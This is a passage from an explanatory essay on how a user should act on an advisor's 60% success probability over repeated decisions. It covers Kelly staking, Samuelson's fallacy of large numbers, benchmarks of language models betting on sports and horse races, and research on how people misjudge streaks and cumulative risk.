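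In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), Samuelson conceded that a Kelly bettor will, with odds that approach one, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". He did not accept that ending up ahead in nearly all cases makes up for the cases where the bettor ends up behind. A simulation that Ziemba (2016) describes in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* gives an idea of how bad those cases can be. Each of 1,000 simulated investors started with 1,000 and made 700 bets that returned 1.14 on average for each 1 staked.

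| | Full Kelly stake | Half Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Ended with more than 100 times the start | 166 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Did not end ahead | 130 of 1,000 | 46 of 1,000 |
| Worst final wealth | 18 | 145 |

Ziemba, a long-time advocate of Kelly betting, agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct and that the rule maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility. He defends it as useful for investors who want long-run growth and can tolerate very large swings in their wealth.

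Others think that growth needs no such defence. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that an expected value averages over many imagined versions of a person, while a real person lives through one series in time. On their account, the rational aim for an individual is the growth rate over time, and the logarithm follows because gains and losses multiply, not from anyone's tastes. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* similarly objects that the counter-examples of Samuelson and Robert Merton rely on events whose probability approaches zero over time, but it acknowledges that the time available in economic problems may often not be very long.

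That admission seems to me decisive for advice. Over 100 recommendations, a user who stakes the full Kelly fraction on a true 60% still has about an 18% chance of ending with less than they started with, and one who stakes half of it has about a 6% chance. Neither is making a mistake. Staking 20% maximizes growth, but the theory doesn't establish that a user should want maximum growth. Most people appear to be more cautious than logarithmic utility implies, so for them 20% is closer to an upper limit than to a recommendation.

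### How people choose stakes when they know the probability

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads, the same figure as the advisor's. Players could stake any part of their balance on each flip and kept what they had at the end, up to a maximum of $250. They knew there was a maximum but learned the amount only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

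About 95% of players would have reached the maximum payout if they had bet a constant 10–20% of their balance on heads. Only 21% reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players staked their whole balance on a single flip, which carries a 40% chance of ruin even on heads. The average bet was a sensible 15% of the balance, but many players staked very little and then far too much, and some raised their stakes after losses. Two thirds bet on tails at least once. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them did not noticeably benefit from it.

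Most of these players could not turn an accurate probability, printed in bold, into a sound series of bets. The sample is small, and some players may have been careless because the balance was only $25.

### How language models choose stakes

AI advisors may choose stakes on a user's behalf, so it matters how well they choose them. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, play a simulated slot machine with a starting balance of $100. The paper uses "addiction" to mean patterns of betting, not craving. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it lost 10% on average and the best choice was not to bet. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose any amount from $5 to $100. It could stop at any point.

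With a fixed $10 stake, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model, compared with between 5% and 72% when models chose the stake. Models that could choose raised the share of their balance at risk by an average of 58% after one loss and by 28% after one win. In the fixed games, the share rose by 10% after one loss, only because $10 is a larger share of a smaller balance.

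Freedom to choose allowed larger bets, which could have explained the difference on its own. Lee and colleagues therefore ran three of the models again with the same maximum stake in both kinds of game. Bankruptcy was still higher when the models could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum. A further test on the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B separated the choice of a stake from the chance to revise it:

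| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Fixed stake of $70 | 2% |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model picks again every round, up to the whole balance | 80% |

The damage came from the decision about how much to bet after a loss. But with a fixed stake this model usually stopped at its first loss, so the gap partly reflects how long it kept playing. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The test is still useful because it isolates the choice of stake more cleanly than experiments with real betting markets do.

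### Betting against a margin

Real bets rarely pay even odds, and the difference changes the right stake. If a winning £1 bet brings a profit of b pounds, the Kelly fraction becomes

f = (b × p − q) / b

A bookmaker sets odds whose implied probabilities add up to more than 100%, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin. With a margin of 5.3% on two equally likely outcomes, a winning £1 bet makes a profit of about 90p. The break-even probability is then 52.7%, and the right stake for a bettor who is right 60% of the time drops from 20% to 15.5%. Racetracks that pool all bets take a share, called the takeout, before paying winners. With a takeout of 20% and two equally popular outcomes, a winning £1 bet makes a profit of 60p, so the break-even probability is 62.5%. An advisor that is right 60% of the time loses money there at any stake, and the formula gives a negative number, which means the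 user should not bet.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested models against a bookmaker's margin of this size. Each model bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time, over 120 matchdays. Its goal was to make its money grow as much as possible in the long run. It received historical match and player data and the bookmakers' odds, wrote its own forecasting programs, chose its own bets and stakes, and saw the results after each matchday. Five models ran the season five times each, and the researchers scaled the starting balance to £100,000 for ease of comparison.

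| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Every model lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six lost everything. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but in nine runs the model bet without using that rule or any other principled way of setting stakes, and in seven it wrote code for the rule and never ran it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly fraction but failed to call it, and one of its runs ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently used fractional Kelly stakes, and in one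 run it cut the fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of drawdowns. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the only models that avoided ruin in every run.

Grady and colleagues attributed the losses mainly to the models' probabilities, which were less accurate than those implied by the odds, rather than to poor stakes. The margin added to the losses, since even a bettor as accurate as the bookmaker loses about 5% of every sum staked. Without an advantage, a good staking rule can only slow the losses. The experiment required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny, and one GPT-5.4 run correctly applied the Kelly rule by switching to penny bets after concluding that it could not beat the market. A human with two years' experience of football modelling made 5.1% over the season with only 39 bets, though that strategy's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of a loss. One season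 is too short to rank bettors whose results are this close.

*JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a harsher market, where the takeout was about 20%. It had 29 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, forecast 324 Japanese horse races from early 2024, with five runs each. The benchmark set the stakes, so the results reflect the models' forecasts and not their judgement about how much to bet. It staked the Kelly fraction, up to 1% of the money available, under one rule and 100 yen on every race under the other.

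All 29 models lost money on average under both rules. With the capped Kelly stakes, average returns ran from −3.2% for GPT-6 Astra to −67.5%. Of the 145 runs, 13 made a profit and none went bankrupt, whereas six runs in KellyBench were ruined. This difference fits what the ruin formula implies about small stakes, although the models, the sport and the number of bets also differ. Small stakes can still lead to large losses over enough unfavourable bets, and runs under this rule averaged 163 bets.

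The takeout explains much of this, but overconfidence also contributed. The models made their forecasts without seeing the odds, and the Kelly rule then selected the horses that a model rated more highly than the market did, including those the model had overrated. All nine models that Xie and colleagues examined most closely overstated the chance of winning on the selected bets. In one set of runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its selected horses an average 17.5% chance, but 7.2% of them won, even though it had been too cautious across all its top picks. Resizing the stakes would not have helped much. When Xie and colleagues recalculated one model's selected bets with equal stakes, the loss was 55% of the money staked instead of 56%.

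In a separate test, five models had access to the odds, and their top choice was almost always the favourite. Equal bets on that choice lost between 22% and 25%, close to the takeout. Three of the five found no bet worth taking based on their own probabilities, and not betting was better advice than any of the bets.

### What a stake adds to the advice

Advice that gives a probability but no stake is therefore incomplete for anyone who will follow it repeatedly. With the advisor's 60% chance of success, the chance of ruin can be near zero for a user who stakes a thirtieth of their savings and 13% for one who stakes a fifth. Even at 60%, no one should take the bet if a success pays too little.

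An advisor can't work out the right stake from the probability alone, because the stake also depends on how the user feels about losses and what other money they have. The advisor can ask about both, give the payout and the break-even probability, and describe the same losing streak at different stakes. Five losses in a row would cost the user 23% of their money if they staked 5% of what remained each time, 41% at 10% and 67% at 20%.

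## When a single probability is enough for a rational decision

For some decisions, a stated probability is all the information about risk that a rational person needs. If a user follows one recommendation and knows what success and failure would bring, the probability of success determines the whole outcome distribution, because failure has the remaining probability. *Expected-utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice under risk, requires no other information about risk. Under this theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting the utility of each possible result by its probability.

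Write G for the utility of success, L for that of failure and N for that of doing nothing. Following the recommendation is better than doing nothing if

p > (N − L) / (G − L)

The advisor supplies p, and the user combines it with their own values to decide. For a user with £3,000 and the cautious utility function −1/wealth, the threshold is 51.7% for a £100 stake and 60% for a £600 stake, so a recommendation with a 60% probability of success is worth following at any stake below £600. A less cautious user has lower thresholds but can use the same 60%.

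In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of someone who assigns a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 to having none in the rain. This person should carry one whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, that rule is the best one for a person who has only this forecast, even if a better forecaster exists. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states the guarantee for any way of scoring how bad each result is. The guarantee holds only on average, and Gopalan and Hu warn that it can fail for a subgroup, such as patients with a certain medical history.

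Doubt about the 60% doesn't affect a single decision either, as long as the user can't learn more first. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) shows that the probabilities for n occurrences depend on the first n moments of the uncertain rate, which are the averages of the rate, its square, and so on up to its nth power. For example, two recommendations both succeed with probability 36% if the rate is known to be 60%, but with probability 37% if it is equally likely to be 50% or 70%.

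### What a series requires

For a series of recommendations, the 60% is enough if the results are independent, the rate is known, the stakes are given and the user can do the arithmetic. Expected-utility theory assumes that the decision-maker can calculate effortlessly, but finding the 1.7% chance of an overall loss after 100 recommendations requires adding 50 binomial probabilities.

Someone who values every pound equally needs only a single probability for each recommendation, because expected values add even when the results are related. To this person, 100 recommendations with £100 staked on each are worth £2,000, whether they are independent or all bets on the same event. Most people value money in nearly this way when the stakes are small compared with their wealth. For a person with £1 million and logarithmic utility, 100 bets that all succeed or fail together are worth only about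 £48 less than a certain £2,000.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, offers a more general defence of acting on single probabilities. If someone's predictions are calibrated on a finite set of decisions, separately for each group of decisions with the same utility at stake, then the expected utilities add up to exactly the total utility that the person will receive. The proof doesn't assume independence, but it requires calibration on the user's own decisions. For the advisor's user, exactly 60 of the 100 recommendations would have to succeed, which has only about an 8% chance if they are independent. Höltgen shows that approximate calibration gives approximately the right total, but a user with limited savings wants to know how far off the total might be. Calibration also determines only how many events will occur, not which ones, so the order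 of gains and losses can still vary.

### Samuelson's colleague

Even when all these conditions hold, it is not obvious that someone who dislikes a single bet should want a long series of them. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson describes offering some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to take 100 such bets, since the law of large numbers made a profit virtually sure. The colleague needed only 34 correct calls out of 100 to come out ahead. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson puts the expected gain from the 100 bets at $5,000 and the chance of a loss at about 1 in 2,300.

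Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser can't hold both preferences if they would refuse the single bet at every wealth level that the series could reach. The 100 bets are a binding contract, so the colleague can neither stop midway nor learn from early tosses whether the coin is biased. Samuelson only sketched the proof, and Stefánsson sets it out from the last bet backwards:

1. After 99 bets, the colleague's wealth has changed by somewhere between −$9,900 and +$19,800. By assumption, the colleague would refuse one more bet anywhere in that range.
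2. Whatever the first 99 bets bring, the colleague would therefore rather not have the 100th, and so prefers a package of 99 bets to a package of 100.
3. By the same reasoning, 98 bets are better than 99, 97 are better than 98, and so on down to none.
4. If preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), no bets are better than 100.

In terms of utility, each bet lowers the average from wherever the earlier bets left it, so 100 bets lower it 100 times.

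On this view, the colleague's mistake was to look only at the chance of coming out ahead and ignore the size of the possible loss, which could reach $10,000. Samuelson considers a rule of always choosing the option more likely to leave you better off. Following it would mean taking a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. It can also lead to circular preferences, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

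Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss, but dividing the same ships among more owners reduces each owner's risk. Similarly, a user who divides a £100 stake among 100 independent recommendations keeps the expected gain of £20 but cuts the standard deviation from £98 to £9.80 and the chance of a loss from 40% to 1.7%.

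### How much the premise assumes

Someone with exponential utility accepts or refuses the same bets however much they have already won or lost. If they refuse one of the advisor's recommendations, they must also refuse a series of them, however long. Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, attributes to Stephen Ross the result that only exponential utility and indifference to risk have this property. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, concludes that Samuelson's argument covers only a small subset of possible utility functions.

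That understates Samuelson's result, which assumes only that someone refuses one particular bet over a limited range of wealth. Suppose a user's utility is −(1.6^−x + 2^−x), where x is wealth in hundreds of pounds. This user becomes less averse to risk as they get richer, so the utility isn't exponential. But one £100 recommendation multiplies the first term by 1.015 on average and the second by 1.1, which lowers expected utility at every level of wealth. The user therefore always refuses it, and must refuse 100 of them too. Wilkinson also states a theorem that anyone whose aversion to risk steadily falls with wealth will choose according to expected value once a bet is repeated often enough. This user is a counter-example, so the theorem needs a further condition on how quickly utility falls as losses grow.

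Hammarlid gives such a condition. As a series gets longer, an overall loss becomes less likely, but the largest possible loss grows. A person accepts a long enough series if the probability of a loss shrinks faster than its harm grows. For the advisor's recommendations, this means the disutility of a loss must grow by less than 50% for each further £100. This matches the ruin formula, in which each further £100 of reserve cuts the chance of ever losing it all by a third. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that it is "quite usual" for people who maximise expected utility to accept a long series of good bets they would refuse one at a time.

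Samuelson warned in a footnote that the theorem might fail for someone who would accept the single bet if they were wealthier. Economists commonly assume that people become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that this assumption makes the colleague's preference harder to defend. The table shows the lowest wealth, in whole dollars, at which someone with a utility of −1/wealth accepts Samuelson's bets.

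| Number of bets in the contract | Wealth needed to accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | $401 |
| 2 | $435 |
| 5 | $580 |
| 11 | $1,103 |

Whelan proves that anyone too poor to accept one small bet is also too poor to accept two, and confirms this numerically for larger bets with standard utility functions. The calculations leave out contracts that could push wealth below zero. Ross allows such contracts, so the two results don't contradict each other.

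Whelan also asks how cautious the colleague must have been, using a coefficient of risk aversion that is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for −1/wealth. With wealth of $10,001, a person refuses the single bet only if their coefficient is above 48, and refuses 100 bets only if it is above 8.5. To refuse the single bet but accept the series, the colleague would need a coefficient both above 48 and below 8.5, which is impossible. Whelan concludes that the colleague was joking or did not maximise expected utility, and puts more of the blame on refusing the single bet than on accepting the series.

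The figure of 8.5 depends almost entirely on one outcome, 100 losses in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰ and would leave the person with $1. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) shows that over a long horizon, an expected-utility maximiser's best choice generally depends on results whose probability approaches zero. A user with £3,000 and a utility of −1/wealth should accept a binding contract for 29 recommendations at £100 each but refuse one for 30, because 30 straight failures, which have a probability of less than 1 in 800 billion, would leave them with nothing. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people ought to choose this way.

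Stefánsson accepts that the proof works for expected-utility maximisers but questions whether rationality requires everyone to be one. The step from 99 bets to 100 relies on a principle called *Event-Wise Dominance*, which applies to a list of events that covers every possibility. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option to another no matter which of the events you learned had happened, you should also prefer it before you learn anything.

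Stefánsson gives the example of a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. If a cautious person learns that the ticket is between 1 and 34, they may choose B, which is then certain to pay. If the ticket is 35 or higher, neither option pays, so they don't mind which they have. But before learning anything they may prefer A, because a 33% chance of $3,500 seems better than a 34% chance of $2,400. Many people think such choices are reasonable even though they violate the principle, so Samuelson's argument shouldn't persuade them that the colleague was irrational.

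A drawback of theories that reject the principle is that they can recommend refusing a bet offered alone but accepting the same bet as one of the many that a person will face in life. Stefánsson acknowledges that a full defence of the colleague would therefore also have to explain why it is right to consider one bet in isolation. Both sides still need the outcome distribution for all 100 bets, since their disagreement is about how to value that distribution.

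### Whether the order of results matters

In all these arguments, utility depends only on final wealth, so the path to it matters little. Eden and colleagues point out that if an investor reinvests all returns, their final wealth depends on the shares of good and bad years, not the order. In a footnote, they exclude people who change their stakes in response to results, such as gamblers who double the stake after every loss.

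But expected-utility theory doesn't require utility to depend only on final wealth. Suppose the user has £3,000, stakes £300 on each recommendation and has to pay a £2,500 bill after the first ten. There is a 17% chance that they can't pay it, and any gains from the next 90 recommendations would come too late. If missing the payment would harm them, we can count that harm as part of the outcome.

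Being able to stop also changes the value of a series. Take again a user with a utility of −1/wealth and a stake of £100. They need wealth of £500 to accept one recommendation and £520 to accept a binding pair, but only £475 if they can abandon the pair after a failure. A user with £490 should therefore refuse a single recommendation but accept a pair that they can abandon. They end with £490 if the first recommendation succeeds and the second fails, and stop with £390 if the first fails. Whelan cites a proof by the economist Christian Gollier that this effect holds whenever aversion to risk falls with wealth, and that having more rounds left lowers the wealth needed further. Whelan doubts that the effect explains the colleague's offer, because someone who stops early can't count on the law of large numbers.

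Distress during a losing streak can also be given a monetary value. Over 100 recommendations, the expected gain is £2,000 and the chance of at least five failures in a row is 46%. A user who is otherwise neutral about risk should accept the series if they would pay less than about £4,360 to avoid such a streak. If failures cluster so that the chance of the streak is 90%, the limit falls to about £2,200.

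How often a user looks at the results could also matter. Suppose someone feels each loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. One recommendation is then worth 0.6 × £100 − 0.4 × £200 = −£20 to them. If they check every result, 100 recommendations are worth −£2,000, but if they see only the total, the series is worth about £1,990. Samuelson's colleague described a similar aversion to the $100 loss, and the contract provided for a single result at the end. Whelan thinks this kind of loss aversion is the most likely explanation of the refusal.

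Expected-utility theory can accommodate all of these preferences, but if any feeling can count as part of an outcome, the theory rules out very little until the user says which feelings matter and how much.

### The repeated investment and the one-off medical choice

A user who follows one £100 recommendation can therefore decide using only the 60% probability and the payoffs, as can a millionaire who follows 100 such recommendations. A user with £3,000 who commits to 100 recommendations at £300 each also needs to know how uncertain the 60% is, because that uncertainty can make their chance of ruin about ten times higher.

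Even a decision made only once is one of many risky decisions in a person's lifetime. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that, on common assumptions, rational people are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action over time. Wilkinson replies that the risk of rare decisions with very high stakes doesn't average out over the long run. For example, someone might have to choose between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101 people. If their utility equals the square root of the number cured, they should prefer the certain cure unless the choice will recur more than 2,540 times.

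Serious medical decisions are often of this rare kind. Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with a particular genetic mutation. Suppose that the only question is whether to have preventive surgery, and that surgery would cut the risk to 7%. A woman in this position should choose surgery if she considers the operation less than 80% as bad as the cancer. She will decide only once, so she can't have a losing streak. But she needs both the 87% and the 7%, and if cancers differ greatly in severity, the probability of getting cancer at all is too coarse.

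Even if her true risk is as likely to be 80% as 94%, that uncertainty matters only if a further test could resolve it before she decides. Whether the 87% applies to her is a more serious question, since other doctors might have put her in a different reference class.

Höltgen's guarantee about total utility gives her little reassurance, because a prediction for a single decision can be exactly calibrated only if it is 0 or 100%. Expected-utility theory doesn't rely on repetition, so it can still justify her using the 87%. A hospital planning treatment for 100 such women faces a series of decisions, so the difference between a firm 87% and an uncertain one matters again for its planning.

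## What people infer about repeated outcomes from one probability

A user who knows only that the advisor succeeds 60% of the time could work out the distribution of outcomes if the results are independent. Most users will rely on intuition instead of doing the arithmetic. Psychologists and economists have measured how accurate that intuition is.

### Estimating the spread

Klos, Weber and Weber (2005), in *Investment decisions and time horizon*, asked business graduate students to judge four simple gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times. One was the coin toss that Samuelson offered his colleagues. For each gamble, the students estimated the standard deviation of the final result, the chance of an overall loss, the average loss if there was one, and the chance of ending within a fixed distance of the expected value. Rao, Dunn and colleagues (2015) describe the design in *The neural correlates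 of risky decision making across short and long runs*.

The students knew whether each of the first three quantities rises or falls as the number of plays grows, but their estimates were too high, at least for 50 plays. The true chance of an overall loss in Samuelson's bet is 50% for one play, 19% for five and 0.8% for 50.

They thought repetition raises the fourth quantity, the chance that the final result is close to the expected value, when it lowers it. For the 60% advisor, the chance that the final result lies within £100 of the expected value is 60% after one recommendation and 8% after 100. As the series gets longer, the average gain per recommendation settles near £20, but the total tends to be further from its expected value in pounds.

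The students' sense of a gamble's risk tracked the chance of a loss, the average size of a loss and the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the expected value. It had little to do with their estimates of the standard deviation. For the advisor, the coefficient of variation falls from 4.9 for one recommendation to 0.49 for 100, although the standard deviation rises tenfold. The students accordingly saw less risk in longer series and accepted them more readily, as Samuelson's colleague did.

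In *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, Zeisberger (2022) found that people give special weight to the chance of a loss in both single and repeated decisions. A user who thinks the chance of an overall loss after 100 recommendations is 10%, when it is 1.7%, may therefore turn down a series that they would accept if they knew the true figure.

In *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, Urminsky (2014) asked online participants to imagine ten events with a 50% chance each, such as coin flips, shots at a goal or answers to a survey, and to estimate how likely each total from 0 to 10 was. They could earn up to $1 for accuracy. Their average estimate of the mean was 5.04, close to the correct 5, but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 4.93, about twice the correct 2.5. They gave too much probability to the extreme totals and to exactly five, and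 too little to totals like three or seven.

Some of the excess came from participants who gave every total about the same chance or assigned all the probability to one total. After Urminsky removed these and other implausible answers, the variance was still 3.55. Statistical training helped only partly. The variance was 3.68 among 87 MBA students who had taken at least one statistics course. At a conference on judgement and decision-making, only 42% of the attendees who chose among six ready-made charts picked the correct one.

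For ten events, a correlation of ρ between every pair multiplies the variance by 1 + 9ρ. The participants' variance of 4.93 would therefore be correct for events with a correlation of about 0.11, but the coin flips were independent. For a real advisor, this mistake could happen to bring the user closer to the truth, since doubt about whether the success rate is 50% or 70% produces a correlation of 0.042. But the user would be just as wrong as the participants about an advisor whose success rate is well established.

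The way researchers ask the question also affects the answers. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found that people give a range of outcomes more total probability when it is split into more categories. In their first experiment, the average estimate for exactly five heads in ten flips was 20% when participants gave a figure for each of the 11 totals, and 39% when they split the probability between five heads and anything else. The correct answer is 24.6%. After allowing for this effect, the researchers judged people's beliefs about ten flips to be reasonably accurate. Urminsky's 11 categories may therefore have inflated the estimates for extreme outcomes. But the categories can't explain the whole error, because participants who filled in 11 categories for the heights of American men, which have almost the same distribution, gave much more accurate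 estimates.

The evidence is stronger for long series. Benjamin and colleagues divided the possible numbers of heads in 1,000 flips into five categories of nearly equal probability, so a tendency to spread probability evenly would have made the answers more accurate.

| Heads in 1,000 flips | True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–487 | 21.5% | 26% |
| 488–496 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 497–503 | 18% | 21% |
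| 504–512 | 20% | 13.5% |
| 513–1,000 | 21.5% | 27% |

Participants gave the two outer categories a combined 53% instead of 43%. They also overestimated the middle category, as if a long series either matches the stated percentage almost exactly or ends up far from it.

### Predicting the next result after a streak

People in the middle of a losing streak also have to judge what will happen next. With a fair coin, many expect the streak to reverse, a mistake known as the *gambler's fallacy*. When Benjamin and colleagues asked how often heads came up in simulated coin flips, participants on average said 44–50% for the first flip but 32–37% for a flip that followed nine heads. Fewer than half of the participants seem to have made this mistake, but far fewer made the opposite mistake of expecting the streak to continue.

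The same people's answers were inconsistent. Their estimates for flips after a streak implied that nine heads in ten flips are at least 20 times as common as ten heads, while their estimates for the total number of heads implied the correct ratio of about 10. They were therefore not applying a single mistaken theory of coins, so telling a user that earlier results don't affect later ones may correct one belief and leave others unchanged.

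In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) examined when people expect a streak to reverse. In six experiments, participants saw sequences of eight results from a random mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market, and predicted the next result. Some knew the exact long-run rate, some knew that it was one of three equally likely rates, and some knew nothing about it. Participants usually expected a streak to continue, and the longer it was, the more strongly they expected this. The exception was a random device with a known rate of 50%, where they leaned towards expecting a reversal.

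Rao and Hastie favour the economist Matthew Rabin's model, in which people imagine that results are drawn from a small urn and not put back. Suppose a user pictures the 60% advisor as an urn with six successes and four failures. After one failure, six of the nine remaining balls are successes, so the next recommendation seems to have a 67% chance of success. The chance seems to rise to 75% after two failures, 86% after three, and 100% after four, when the urn has no failures left. The true chance stays at 60%. But if the user is unsure of the rate, a run of failures also suggests that the urn held more failures to begin with. As the streak grows, this second effect can outweigh the first, and the user begins to expect more failures.

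An AI advisor resembles the second case. The user can see that a coin has two sides, but must rely on the advisor for the 60% figure. The success of investment recommendations also depends on markets and on the advisor's skill, and people usually expected streaks in markets and in the performance of goal-directed people to continue. Some users may still treat the stated figure as a fixed property of the advisor, expect a success to be "due" after losses and raise their stake. Such an expectation may explain some of the bets that Haghani and Dewey's players placed on tails, even though they knew that the coin favoured heads.

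People can expect past success or failure to continue even when skill is impossible. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports five experiments in which more than 12,000 people predicted fair coin tosses and then estimated how many of another 20 they would get right. The right answer is 10, whatever their earlier results. Each extra success raised the average estimate by between 0.7 and 1.2, and lucky participants also took riskier bets. People who knew more about probability were influenced just as strongly by their earlier results.

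This doesn't contradict the gambler's fallacy, which concerns a coin's results. Roberts and colleagues asked about a person's record of predicting those results. An advisor's successes and failures are also a record of predictions, so this experiment is probably the better guide to how users react. Unlucky participants were too pessimistic by a wider margin than lucky ones were too optimistic, especially with virtual coins. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people who did badly became suspicious of the program.

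### What a losing streak should teach

Expecting a streak to continue is partly right when the advisor's success rate is uncertain, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much the streak should change the user's estimate. Suppose a user sees a 90% chance that an advisor is right 60% of the time and a 10% chance that it is right only 40% of the time. Five failures in a row have probability 0.4⁵, or 1.0%, with the better advisor and 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, with the worse one, so the streak is 7.6 times as likely with the worse advisor. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 7.6 gives 7.6 to 9, or a 46% chance that the advisor is the worse one.

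The same losing streak should affect users differently, depending on how suspicious they were at the start and what they suspected. The streak is only 3.1 times as likely from an advisor that is no better than a coin toss as from one with a 60% success rate.

| Suspicion before the streak | After five failures, if the suspected rate is 40% | After five failures, if the suspected rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
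| 1% | 7% | 3% |
| 10% | 46% | 25% |
| 50% | 88% | 75% |

For the user who initially saw a 10% chance that the advisor's success rate was only 40%, the losing streak lowers the chance that the next recommendation succeeds from 58% to 51%. At even odds, a risk-neutral user should still take that recommendation, but the Kelly fraction drops from 16% of their wealth to less than 2%. The streak therefore justifies a much smaller stake, even though the advisor probably still has the higher success rate.

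In this example, each failure multiplies the odds against the advisor by 1.5 and each success divides them by 1.5. Five successes after the streak would bring the suspicion back to 10%.

Picking the worst streak out of a long record misleads because it leaves out the successes around it. The factor of 7.6 applies to five recommendations chosen before anyone knows the results, such as the first five or the next five. If the user instead looks back over 100 recommendations, the probability of finding five failures in a row somewhere is 98% with a success rate of 40% and 46% with a success rate of 60%. The streak is then only about twice as likely from the worse advisor, so the 10% suspicion that the advisor is the worse one should rise to 19%, not 46%.

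Even that suspicion is too high if the user can see the whole record. If 60 of the 100 recommendations succeeded and 40 failed, it should fall to about 1 in 30,000, because there were 20 more successes than failures. A losing streak in a good record would still be a warning if the user suspected that the advisor had recently got worse.

Stories from other users need the same caution. If a million people each follow an advisor whose advice succeeds 60% of the time, and the results are independent, about 10,000 of them will have five failures in a row at the start. These are the people most likely to complain in public, so a reader who sees a few dozen such complaints learns almost nothing about the success rate.

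### Judging risks that add up

The chance of at least one losing streak in a long series is a cumulative risk. In *Narrative visualizations*, Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) review earlier research in which people underestimated cumulative risks on average. They note that this average may combine one group that underestimates severely with another that overestimates slightly.

Data from a website that estimated the risk of meeting someone with COVID-19 show errors of both kinds. In *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation*, Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2023) analysed quiz answers that 4,841 visitors gave between September 2021 and January 2022. The visitors estimated the chance that at least one person was infected in a coffee shop with 20 people, a grocery store with 50, a cinema with 100 and a graduation ceremony with 1,000,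 all in their area. The researchers compared the answers with estimates from local case numbers.

The average error was small, an underestimate of 2.5 percentage points. But 37% of visitors underestimated the risk by more than 10 points on average, and 28% overestimated it by more than 10. Visitors tended to overestimate the risk for 20 people and underestimate it for 100 and 1,000, so their estimates rose too slowly with the size of the event. If 1% of the local population is infected, the true chance that at least one person at the event is infected is 18% for 20 people, 63% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000.

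This pattern may arise because people don't grasp how quickly small chances accumulate, or because they avoid the ends of a 0–100% slider when unsure, which raises low answers and lowers high ones. Sinclair and colleagues found that participants still underestimated the figure for 1,000 people by 8.4 points in places where the true figure was 90% or less. The underestimate is therefore not due only to true values close to 100%, but unsure participants would still answer too low in these places. Under either explanation, people who rely on these estimates will worry too much about a few exposures and too little about many.

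Suppose one in 500 of an advisor's recommendations is a fraud. A user who follows ten of them has a 2% chance of encountering at least one, and a user who follows 1,000 has an 86% chance. If users err as the website's visitors did, a general warning that "small risks add up" would help the second user but might frighten the first away from good advice. Each user needs the probability for the number of recommendations they will follow.

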